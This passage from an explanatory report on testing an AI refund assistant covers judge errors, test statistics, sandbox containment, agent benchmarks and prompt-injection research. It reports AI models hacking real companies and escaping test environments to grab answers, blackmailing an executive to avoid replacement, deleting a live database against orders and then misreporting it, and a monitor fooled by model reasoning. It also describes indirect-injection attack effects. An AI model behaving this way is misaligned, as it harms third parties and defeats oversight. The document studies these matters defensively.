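The last row is included because an unexpected change is also a failure. Some claims have more than one acceptable outcome. For example, if the date on a receipt is unreadable, the retailer might accept either a refusal or a referral to the clerk. The tester should list both in advance to avoid arguing later about which is acceptable.

The tester also has to decide when a run ends. Scoring the first path on the map requires letting the second model summarise the record, then filing another claim to see whether the false history changes the decision.

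End-state scoring misses some failures. If the assistant tells one customer about another's order, every record is still correct. To catch this, a tester can put a different invented phrase in each dummy customer's file and search the replies for phrases that belong to someone else. An application can also reach the right state in the wrong way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, found this problem in a benchmark where models must exploit a known software flaw. A model could sometimes produce the required damage without using the flaw, for instance by overloading the target. In *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025, CAISI describes adding a rule that such attempts fail.

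The refund assistant might correctly refuse to refund the coat, but only because it mistook the customer for someone else. The tester can detect this with two claims that are identical except that one is made after three months, which the assistant should refuse, and the other after three weeks, which it should approve. If the assistant refuses both, it was right about the first only by luck.

CAISI also recommends preventing models from editing the files that determine their score. The refund assistant can write to customer records, so a tester should count payments in the payment service's log, which the assistant can't change.

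### Errors made by model-based judges

Code can't easily score some things, such as whether a refusal gave the customer the true reason or whether a case note is accurate. Someone has to read the text to decide. People read slowly, so testers often give this work to another model, called a judge. A judge can miss real failures and flag responses that were fine.

The language model that reviewed alarms for He and colleagues' code scanner missed 18% of the real problems and accepted 21% of the false alarms.

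A judge of refund decisions might do much better, since reading a receipt is easier than following data through code. But a tester still has to measure the judge's error rates, which matter most when failures are rare. Suppose the assistant gets 10 out of 1,000 decisions wrong, and the judge has the same error rates as He and colleagues' reviewer. It would catch about eight of the 10 bad decisions and wrongly flag about 212 good ones, so the assistant would appear to fail 22% of the time instead of 1%. Even a judge that caught 95% of bad decisions and wrongly flagged only 1% of good ones would flag about as many good decisions as bad.

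If the tester knows both error rates, a correction is possible:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With He and colleagues' rates, this gives (22.04% − 21.43%) / (82.11% − 21.43%), or 1%. But if the real false-alarm rate were just one percentage point lower than the tester thought, the corrected figure would be far too low. It usually takes less work to have a person read everything the judge flags, plus a random sample of what it passed. Without the sample, nobody would see the failures the judge missed.

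CAISI reports several ways to improve a judge. Reviewer models became more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task, and they worked best with concrete examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. CAISI starts with reviewers that flag too much and then narrows the criteria, because a person can discard a false alarm but won't notice a missed case. It also runs several reviewer models and examines the cases where they disagree. Many of these disagreements come from unclear rules. Rewriting the rules in the task prompts also reduced false alarms. CAISI gives no error rates, so it is hard to tell how much each step helps.

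Disagreement between judges could be just as useful to a retailer. If two judges read the same policy and disagree about whether a scuffed shoe is faulty, the policy may be unclear, and the clerks probably disagree about such cases too.

The reasoning of the model being judged may also mislead the judge. The AI developer Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught three incidents in which its models attacked real companies during tests. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would have caught two of the incidents but missed the third, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the companies were simulated. Three cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they are a good reason to show a refund judge the receipt, the policy and the payment log, and to leave out the assistant's explanation unless the judge is scoring the explanation.

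### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the tester runs 50 claims that the policy forbids, and the assistant refuses them all. The failure rate might be zero, but a model that fails occasionally could also get through 50 claims without a mistake. If each run fails with probability *p*, the chance of 50 clean runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> = 5.8%.

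The 95% upper bound on the true rate is 5.8%, meaning that a clean result would turn up less than one time in 20 if the true rate were any higher. For larger tests, three divided by the number of clean runs is a good approximation of the bound.

| Runs with no failures | 95% upper bound | Bad decisions this allows in 20,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 1,160 |
| 300 | 1.0% | About 200 |
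| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 20 |

Even after 300 clean runs, a retailer with 20,000 requests a year could face up to 200 bad decisions a year. If all 200 were wrong automatic payments, they could cost up to $20,000. The actual number may be far lower, but the test hasn't shown that. If three of the 300 runs had failed, the observed failure rate would be 1% and the upper bound about 2.6%, or a little over 500 bad decisions a year.

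The last column assumes that the test claims resemble the 20,000 requests. Ideally, the tester draws the test claims at random from old claims. Tests made up entirely of late returns give a bound only for late returns. Missed failures also raise the upper bound. If a judge catches only 82% of failures, 300 runs without a flag give an upper bound of about 1.2%.

Rare failures matter more when an attacker is trying to cause them. If an attack works 2% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance (1 − 0.98<sup>100</sup>) of succeeding at least once. A tester who tries the same attack 50 times has a 36% chance of never seeing it work, and might record it as harmless. OWASP AI Exchange therefore asks testers to report how often they could reproduce a finding, and not to dismiss a severe outcome because it is rare.

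Retailers also care about consistency, since two customers with the same faulty kettle should get the same answer. One measure of this is pass^k (read "pass to the power k"), the chance that all *k* runs of the same task succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability 90%, then for eight runs

pass^8 = 0.9<sup>8</sup> = 43%.

An assistant that handles a claim correctly nine times out of ten will therefore probably make at least one mistake in eight attempts. People can easily confuse pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs succeed, with pass@k, the chance that at least one does, which in this example is almost 100%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can generate eight solutions and keep the one that works, but not a refund desk, which can't undo wrong payments by getting a later one right.

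To estimate pass^k, a tester can run a task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and calculate the chance that *k* runs picked at random from the *n* all succeeded. That chance is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* successes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. With 18 successes in 20 runs, the estimate of pass^8 is 35%. Raising the observed 90% success rate to the eighth power would give 43%, but that shortcut overstates consistency on average when there are few runs.

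### When runs are not independent

All of these calculations assume that the runs are independent. In practice, results often depend on each other, so a large number of runs may provide little information.

Tests often repeat a few claims many times. Suppose the 300 clean runs came from 10 claims, each run 30 times. If the model always gives the same answer to the same claim, the tester has 10 independent results instead of 300, and the upper bound for the share of claims it gets wrong rises from 1% to 26%. For real models, the effective number of results is somewhere between 10 and 300. Testers who want to know about customers in general should usually add more claims before adding more repeats.

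The same dependence affects pass^k. An assistant could score 90% on 10 types of claim by getting nine right every time and one wrong every time. Its average pass^8 across the types would be 90%. Another assistant that got every type right 90% of the time would have the same overall score, but its average pass^8 would be 43%. The tester can distinguish them by calculating pass^k for each type before averaging. The first assistant probably has one misunderstanding that a developer could find and correct, while the second makes scattered errors.

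Failures may also share a cause, such as a policy page that loads without its table of exclusions. Three hundred runs on a day when the page loads properly will not trigger these failures, so the tester has to break the page deliberately.

Unless the tester resets the stored case notes between runs, a false history from one run may also carry over into a later one. The tester wants this carryover when studying the path through the case note, but runs linked this way can't be counted as separate decisions.

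An attacker's attempts are not independent either. Someone who learns from each refusal may do better than 87% in 100 tries, and someone whose wording always triggers a filter may never succeed. The retailer can also block an account after several suspicious claims. OWASP AI Exchange allows testers to take such a response into account if the attack sets off an alert and the response would come fast enough to limit the harm.

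### Keeping the test away from real customers

A live test of the refund assistant is likely to produce wrong payments, so the tester has to make sure no real money moves. In 2026, several large AI developers disclosed that their test environments had failed to contain the models.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had broken into a total of three real organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026). The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional company's computers to retrieve a hidden piece of text. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the exercises, had left the internet connected, although the models had been told in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet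 access.

In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and the model got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. In another, a model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. In the last, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

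Other developers had used Irregular too. Meta disclosed on 5 August that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a Meta model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. OpenAI had reported a similar case the day before, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May during an Irregular test. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that the model guessed one company's password and found credentials for the other two in public repositories. The OpenAI and Google cases also included a fictional target with a real company's name.

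A refund assistant is much less likely than these models to break into anything. The developers had instructed the models to attack, and Anthropic had removed its usual safeguards against cyber misuse for the tests. But the configuration mistakes could happen in any test. A refund test with a working payment key and a connected mail server would pay and email real people without any hacking.

Telling a model that it is in a simulation does not contain it. In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the test setup. It later found a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs, and changed its assessment. Anthropic now thinks its models' reasoning was biased towards treating real systems as simulated, and that the models were reckless in pursuing the task. The model that stopped may have done so by chance, because it continued the attack in most runs when Anthropic reran it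 from points in the same transcript.

Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. The calculation used for refunds shows that three successes in three independent runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%, so they are weak evidence that Gemini would stop in a fourth.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks outside testers to use several layers of protection. By default, the test environment should have no connection except to the model, and testers should confirm this before every evaluation. They should also check that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its intended target often looks for another way. A monitor should watch each run and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope. CAISI is slightly less strict in its cybersecurity tests, where it allows models to install software packages and visit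 approved sites, but it runs its coding tests fully offline. The PyPI incident suggests that any such permission should cover downloads only.

For the refund assistant, a safe environment would include:

- A simulated payment service that records each request and moves no money. It should sometimes return errors or respond late, as the real one does, because an assistant that retries after a timeout might pay twice.
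- Dummy customers with invented orders and histories. At least two are necessary to test whether one can reach the other's data.
- A mail server that stores messages without delivering them.
- A local copy of the policy page, which the tester can alter.
- Passwords and keys that do not work on any live system.
- Company names and web addresses that nobody else uses. The retailer can register a few for the purpose.

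Containing a test may make it less realistic. Anthropic tells testers to write limits into the prompt as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which can mislead the model if they are false. But if a retailer added such an instruction to its refund assistant's prompt, it would no longer be testing the prompt it will use with customers. The retailer should instead rely on the network block and the simulated services, and keep the prompt unchanged.

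A model that recognises a test may also behave differently. When Anthropic recreated the PyPI incident in simulation, two newer models still took harmful actions in some runs, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about what the results imply for real systems. A refund assistant handling a customer named "Test User 1" might be more lenient or stricter than usual, and the tester would not know which. Dummy customers should therefore have ordinary names, untidy receipts and plausible complaints.

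Before each batch of runs, the tester should try to reach an outside website from inside the environment, send an email to an outside address and make a payment with the test key. If any attempt succeeds, the runs should not start.

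## How often do business agents break rules when nobody attacks them?

No one has published a reliable figure for how often business agents break rules in ordinary work, and companies seldom release the records that would show it. The best controlled evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Researchers invent a shop, a bank or a sales office, give an agent rules and tools, and check what it does.

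Most benchmarks count failures of every kind, so their scores don't measure how often agents break rules. An agent that can't find the right form scores the same as one that pays a forbidden refund. Some benchmarks also mix ordinary requests with attempts to manipulate the agent.

### Customer service under a written policy

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 115 tasks at an invented online shop and 50 at an invented airline. The researchers worked at Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Each agent received a written policy and tools for reading and changing the company's database, while a second language model played the customer.

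The tools enforce only some of the rules. If an agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. But the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters, without checking it against the airline's free baggage allowance, which depends on the customer's membership and cabin class. Similarly, the refund assistant's code enforces its $100 limit but not its 30-day rule, which is on a web page.

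A run passes if the database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the facts the customer needed. In 2024 GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 (eight correct runs out of eight) on the shop tasks was about 25%. Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of the tasks at the shop, the airline and a telecoms company that Sierra added later, according to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, an undated web page from 2026. Sierra has also corrected some of the older tasks, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable.

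An 80% pass rate doesn't mean that agents break rules 20% of the time. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can pass a run despite breaking the policy, for instance by processing a return without first getting the customer's explicit confirmation. And in many failed runs, the agent misunderstood a request or forgot the second half of it.

The newest version, *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), is much harder. It uses a fictional bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. An agent has to search them to learn what the bank allows and to discover 51 of its tools. In one task, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the agent to cancel it. On average, each of the 97 tasks requires about 19 documents and nearly 10 tool calls.

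In March 2026 the best model, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of these tasks. Poor searching was only part of the problem. When Shi and colleagues gave the agents exactly the documents they needed, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, still passed only 39.7%. Sierra later measured 37.4% for GPT-5.5 when it did its own searching. By late 2026, the top three models in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* were Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Artificial Analysis runs the tests independently of Sierra, so differences in set-up may account for some of the gain.

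The best current agents therefore fail about half the tasks at the invented bank, but few of the failures look like broken rules. Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs, then grouped the explanations. The four groups they describe cover a little under half of the failures:

| What went wrong | Share of failed runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent searched badly or made an unfounded assumption | About 23% | It recommended credit cards to a customer who had asked about referral bonuses on any account |
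| It missed how products interact | About 14.5% | It chose a savings account with a bonus rate over one that paid more |
| It did things in the wrong order | About 5% | It requested a higher credit limit while a dispute was open, so the bank would reject the request |
| It believed the customer without checking | About 4% | It paid out credits for disputes that the bank was still reviewing |

The last group is closest to a wrongful refund. In tests where agents did their own searching, about four-fifths of runs failed, so 4% of failures would be roughly 3% of all runs. That estimate is rough because a language model sorted the failures and most tasks gave agents no chance to make this mistake. The false claim needn't involve an attack, since an honest customer who had misread an email from the bank could have made it too.

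Sierra's newer results show another kind of breach, in which many models carry out the right actions and then add helpful extras that the customer never approved, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card. Claude Opus 4.7 did this less than Claude Opus 4.6. At the refund desk, an agent with more tools might correctly refund a broken kettle and then cancel the customer's pending order for another one.

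### Tasks that count only if the agent keeps the rules

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) scored rule-keeping separately. It tested agents that operate a web browser in three business applications: a code repository, the back office of an online shop, and a customer relationship management (CRM) system, which records a company's dealings with its customers. The 375 tasks have 3,057 rules in total. Some rules require the agent to ask before deleting a record, some forbid it to invent missing data, and others bar it from certain pages. The agents saw the applicable rules at every step.

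The main measure, completion under policy, counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking any rule. On average, the three agents completed 24.3% of the tasks, but only 15.0% within the rules, so they broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Completed within the rules | Share of completed tasks with a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorkflowMemory | 34% | 20% | About 41% |
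| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% | About 42% |
| WebVoyager | 12.8% | 10.3% | About 20% |

WebVoyager has the lowest share in the last column, which Levy and colleagues attribute to incompetence, since it seldom got far enough into a task for a rule to apply. A more skilled agent can therefore break more rules, because it reaches more points where it can do damage. A retailer that switches to a more capable model would need to repeat its tests even if the old model had passed them.

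About 70% of the breaches came from acting without permission or departing from instructions (which includes making up data). Agents completed 18.2% of tasks within the rules when one rule applied, but 7.1% when five or more did, although their completion rate ignoring the rules hardly changed. A similar drop would occur even if agents followed each rule just as often. An agent that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently, follows all five only 59% of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>).

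All three agents used GPT-4o, so the percentages are out of date. The scoring was also generous, since an agent got credit if any of three attempts succeeded. The test software automatically approved every request for permission, so the results show how often agents asked but not what would have happened if a person had said no. Levy and colleagues did not test the commercial computer-use agents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell.

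### Confidential data and unsafe shortcuts

An agent can also break a rule that nobody wrote down for it. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) filled two test copies of Salesforce's CRM software with invented customers, orders and sales calls. They wrote 4,280 requests, most covering 19 kinds of sales and service work. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 58% of the work when one message contained the whole request, and about 35% when it had to ask for missing details. In 9 of the 20 failed conversations they examined, it had not collected everything it needed.

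Of the 4,280 requests, 480 asked for confidential information, such as another customer's phone number or the company's unpublished pricing strategy. With the ordinary system prompt, none of the nine models refused more than 3% of these requests. Huang and colleagues then added an instruction to decline requests for sensitive information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusals rose from 0.4% to 24.2% on single-message requests, while its success on two kinds of legitimate customer question fell from 38.8% to 33.1%. GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from zero to 62.9% without any drop in its other work, although it completed only 8.5% of that work to begin with. Llama 4 Maverick barely changed. The instruction usually had less effect in longer conversations.

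The agents may have leaked data less often than the near-zero refusal rate suggests. The model-based judge looked for a refusal or some sign that the agent knew the information was confidential, so an agent that tried and failed to find the phone number would still have counted as unaware. The ordinary prompt contained no confidentiality rule, so those agents acted against what a company would want without disobeying their instructions. Their search tools could read other customers' records, which is a fault in the application regardless of how the model responds. The agents had no tools for changing records, so the study provides no evidence about wrong payments or deletions.

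*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 356 tasks in a sealed environment with working tools, including a command line, a file system, a web browser and a messaging program. It reported unsafe behaviour in 49% to 73% of the tasks where the agent reached a point of danger. That range includes tasks with malicious users or deceitful colleagues. When everyone involved had good intentions, the range was 50% to 86%.

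In one of the harmless-looking tasks, GPT-4o made a program work by writing a secret access key directly into its source code, where anyone who could read the code could take it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 behaved unsafely in 86% of tasks with well-meaning users but in only 30% of those with openly malicious ones, so it would have ranked as one of the safest models in a test suite made up of attacks. It had apparently learned in training to recognise bad requests better than unsafe ways of carrying out good ones.

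These percentages overstate how often an agent would cause trouble in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks to offer an easy but unsafe solution and left out runs in which the agent got stuck before reaching it. About 35% of GPT-5's runs got stuck this way. GPT-5 was unsafe in 53% of the remaining runs, so its rate over all tasks was about 34%. Errors by the model-based judge, however, lowered the percentages. In a sample of GPT-4o's runs, the judge rated only 36% as unsafe, while human reviewers rated 72% as unsafe, partly because the judge missed cases where the agent carried out an unsafe request without agreeing to it in words. GPT-5, the newest model tested, is more than a year old.

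### Harmful choices under a goal conflict

In the benchmarks so far, agents mostly break rules through carelessness. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic, Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would knowingly harm its employer to protect its goal or itself. They gave 16 models from several developers access to email at invented companies.

In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions include a goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The company's email, which the model reads, shows that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon with a system that has different goals. The model can write to anyone. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents to a competitor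 whose goals matched their own. Explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced but did not eliminate it.

Critics object that the scenario is contrived. They say a real inbox would not put a threat, a secret and a deadline side by side, and that the story leads the model towards blackmail. Lynch and colleagues concede that they deliberately closed off gentler options, that placing the key facts together may have made blackmail unusually prominent, and that they know of no such case in real use. But they argue that many models reasoned openly about the harm and went ahead, and that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when its reasoning treated the scenario as real (55% of runs) than as a test (7%).

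That comparison counters the objection that the models were merely playing along. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour would occur in a business, because the model itself judged which runs seemed real, and other features of a run may have affected that judgement. For a retailer, the 96% is evidence of what a model may do under extreme conditions, but not of how often those conditions arise.

Newer models do better on the same test. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored perfectly on it. But the scenario has been famous since 2025, so a model may behave well partly because it recognises it.

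The summer's accidents during cybersecurity tests are more troubling because nobody scripted them. According to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), two OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an internet connection its testers hadn't meant to provide and looked up answers on GitHub. In both cases, a difficult goal and a way around it were enough, without any threat to the model. But both happened during hacking exercises, which are very different from business tasks such as handling refunds.

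### Three mistakes in real companies

The public hears about only a few cases from deployed agents, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents break rules. The known cases do show how agents' responses have led to damage in practice.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that he could buy tickets at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. He bought tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its rule did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to the page that stated the rule correctly.

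Moffatt believed the chatbot's answer and acted on it. After that, every system at the airline worked as designed, and the staff who refused his claim applied the policy correctly. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him, but the tribunal found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that a customer had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. The chatbot's answer included a link to the correct page, but the link neither stopped Moffatt from relying on the answer nor protected the airline from liability.

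Air Canada's chatbot may not have used a large language model, since the conversation took place in the month that ChatGPT was released and the airline did not explain to the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The path would be the same if it had. On the refund assistant's map, the path would start at any reply that describes the policy and end with a customer who spends money because of that reply.

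Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who was building an application with it, told the agent not to make any more changes without permission. The agent then used a tool call to run a command that deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it.

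Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in the conversation. The agent had working access to the live database, and no safeguard could block its commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The agent's false report afterwards was a second failure, because a user who believed it would have given up on recoverable data. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security firm NormCyber describes the same pattern, in which an agent does something nobody intended, such as deleting data, and sometimes reports that the task went fine.

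The third case happened inside Meta in March 2026, according to The Information, which saw the company's incident report. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A colleague had an AI agent analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer to the forum without the colleague's approval. The employee followed the answer, which was wrong, and for two hours engineers could access a large amount of company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta rated the incident at its second-highest severity level.

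The agent's only unauthorised action was to post a message on a forum, which a reviewer might have rated as harmless. A person with real access then caused the damage. A code scanner would have traced events only as far as the forum post.

### What the surveys count

Surveys cover more companies than news reports do, but measure something much vaguer. The most quoted figure of 2026 comes from a survey of 202 technology and security leaders by the analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates, reported in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026). Cequence Security, which sells security products, commissioned the survey. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the leaders' companies, and 29% reported a measurable effect on the organisation.

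A further 35.6% said they had caught a near miss before it did material harm. Since 29% and 35.6% add up to about 65%, the headline figure probably combines the two groups. If so, more than half of the companies it counts suffered no measurable effect. "Out of scope" could also cover anything from an unwanted email to a deleted database, and Mascellino's account does not separate agents that went wrong by themselves from agents that someone had attacked.

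The survey also counts companies rather than actions, so a company whose agent went wrong once in a million tasks adds as much to the 65% as one whose agent goes wrong every day. Even if EMA had drawn its 202 respondents at random, chance could move the figure by about seven percentage points either way. The true share may also be higher, because respondents can report only what they noticed. About 47% had no reliable list of their agents, and just over 46% could not easily reconstruct what a given agent had done in the past 30 days.

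Cequence, like the companies behind most similar figures, has an interest in an alarming result. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* cites a report by the security company CrowdStrike in which risky behaviour by agents was growing 2.5 times as fast as risky behaviour by people. That figure doesn't show how much risky behaviour there was in either group, and companies are adding agents far faster than staff, which could explain some of the difference in growth. The article also mentions that testers at Scale AI made a professional services firm's agents break their rules 68% of the time, but those testers were trying to cause failures, so the figure measures behaviour under attack rather than in ordinary use.

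The surveys suggest that many large companies that use agents have seen at least one do something it shouldn't have, and a sizeable minority say the incident mattered. A retailer can't use these results to estimate how many bad refunds to expect.

### From a benchmark to one company's application

Benchmarks don't give a retailer that number either. According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a typical benchmark for service agents ties its tasks to one domain, with its own policy, tools and database. A model that correctly applies a fictional bank's rules on disputes may still misread the retailer's rule on scuffed shoes. Benchmarks also leave out the retailer's own checks, so in the formula from the previous section, they help estimate the chance of a harmful response but not the chance that the retailer's code and clerks let it through.

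How often an agent breaks rules depends as much on the mix of requests as on the rules themselves. Benchmark designers choose difficult cases because easy ones don't distinguish between models. Suppose the refund assistant gets 20% of difficult claims wrong and 0.5% of simple ones. If 5% of claims are difficult, its overall error rate is about 1.5%. In January, when people return unwanted presents without receipts and 30% of claims are difficult, the rate rises to more than 6%, even though the model and the policy are the same.

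Simulated customers are another weakness. Shi and colleagues had people check 194 conversations and found only four in which the simulated customer made a mistake serious enough to spoil the test. The simulator therefore followed its script, but the script may not resemble real customers. They acknowledge that their simulated customers lack the slang, bad grammar and varied expertise of real people. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which used the original τ-bench tasks, concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for human ones.

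Tasks from a public benchmark can also leak into the system being tested. The maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton University, removed one agent's results in December 2025 after finding test tasks in the agent's file of worked examples. Leaks into a model's training data are harder to detect, and an old, widely copied benchmark has had more time to leak. This is another reason to test with the retailer's own past claims, provided nobody has used them to write the prompt.

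Benchmarks are more useful to the retailer as a source of test cases. A tester could take the customer from τ-Knowledge who wrongly believes that a clerk has already approved the claim. The tester could also use a form with a missing order number, as in ST-WebAgentBench, to see whether the assistant asks for the number or makes one up. CRMArena-Pro suggests a customer who asks what the retailer refunded to a neighbour. None of these cases involves an attack, and a test suite written only by security staff could easily omit all three.

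## What can an attacker achieve by steering the response?

A model sometimes mistakenly gives an honest customer a forbidden refund. An attacker tries to cause that mistake, or an effect that no honest request would produce. What the attacker can achieve depends on which sources they can write to, and there are two main positions to write from.

The attacker may be the application's user, such as a customer who wants a refund the policy forbids. The attacker may also be someone who plants text in a web page, email or shared document that the application later reads for another user. This second kind of attacker never has to open the application. When the victim asks an ordinary question, the model reads the planted text with the rest of its input, and any action it takes uses the victim's access.

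### Writing for someone else's model

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of the second position and named it indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues argued that a model that looks things up blurs the line between data and instructions, so letting it read an untrusted page is much like running an untrusted program. They attacked Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and some applications of their own. Bing Chat, which could read the page open in the user's browser, followed instructions on that page that the user couldn't see.

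An attacker can leave such text where a search will find it, email it to the victim, or trick the victim into pasting it. Greshake and colleagues grouped the attacks by effect because techniques change quickly. Their six categories also apply to the refund assistant.

| Effect | General example | Possible case at the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | An email assistant sends private messages to the attacker | A case note makes the clerk's browser send customer details to an outside address |
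| Fraud | A chatbot recommends a phishing site | A tampered policy page leads the assistant to direct customers to a false payment form |
| Intrusion | The attacker uses the model's tools, or stores instructions in its memory | A planted instruction stays in the customer's record and affects later claims |
| Malware | An email assistant forwards the planted text to new victims | Unlikely, because the assistant writes only to the current customer's record |
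| Manipulated content | The model gives a false summary of a document | The second model leaves earlier refusals out of the customer's history |
| Loss of availability | The model stops being useful to its user | Text on the policy page makes the assistant refuse every claim |

One person can hold both positions. The customer is the first model's user and also writes text that reaches the second model through the case note. On that path, the first on the refund assistant's map, a false statement can work as well as a planted instruction, so a tester who plants only instructions would miss attacks that rely on false statements.

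### How often planted instructions work

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated workplace that researchers still use to measure indirect injection. Its four environments are an office suite, a Slack workspace, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every task with every goal in the same environment, which makes 144 pairs for the bank (16 tasks and 9 goals) and 629 across all four environments.

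In each test, the attacker's text is in material the agent reads while working, such as an email or a file. Code then checks the environment to see whether the money moved and, separately, whether the agent finished the user's task. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because text that fooled the agent might also fool the judge.

The original scores are for old models, but the differences between goals are still useful. Attacks on GPT-4o in the Slack environment succeeded 92% of the time, possibly because the attacker controlled much of the text that the tools returned. One travel attack never succeeded. It required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two, which counted as resisting the attack. A retailer would want to record such partial successes, since either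 action alone could do damage.

Newer results vary so much with the design of the attack that no single figure describes how vulnerable a model is. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) used one model to write injections and another to score how close the agent came to following them, then used the scores to guide rewriting. About 5% of these attacks worked on GPT-5, and at least one of four attempts worked in 30% of cases. These figures probably describe different sets of attempts, because if each attempt has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of four works can't exceed 20%. The attacker didn't need to know what the user would ask, since injections tuned to a range of typical tasks did at least as well as those written for one. But injections developed on small open models did not work on GPT-5.

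An attack's success also depends on where its text enters the application. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compared identical text placed either in a tool's output or in the description that tells the model what the tool does. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of runs when the text was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 54.9% to 6.8%. Across 13 models, 35 of the 78 possible pairs switched order in the safety ranking when the text moved. For most models, testing only tool outputs missed little risk (the median underestimate was 1.4 percentage points), but a company can't know in advance whether its model is an exception. The retailer should therefore test the receipt and the policy page separately, even when the attack text is the same.

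AgentDojo's attacker goals usually have little to do with the user's request, which may make them easier to resist. In *On Task, Off Track*, published this month, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that leave most of a legitimate answer intact. In their example, a user asks for a workshop announcement, and the planted text changes the starting time from 10 to 11. They compared such attacks with ordinary ones on seven models, using two agent benchmarks (one of them AgentDojo) and ten sets of language tasks. They allowed three tries per case and did not count errors that the model also made without an attack.

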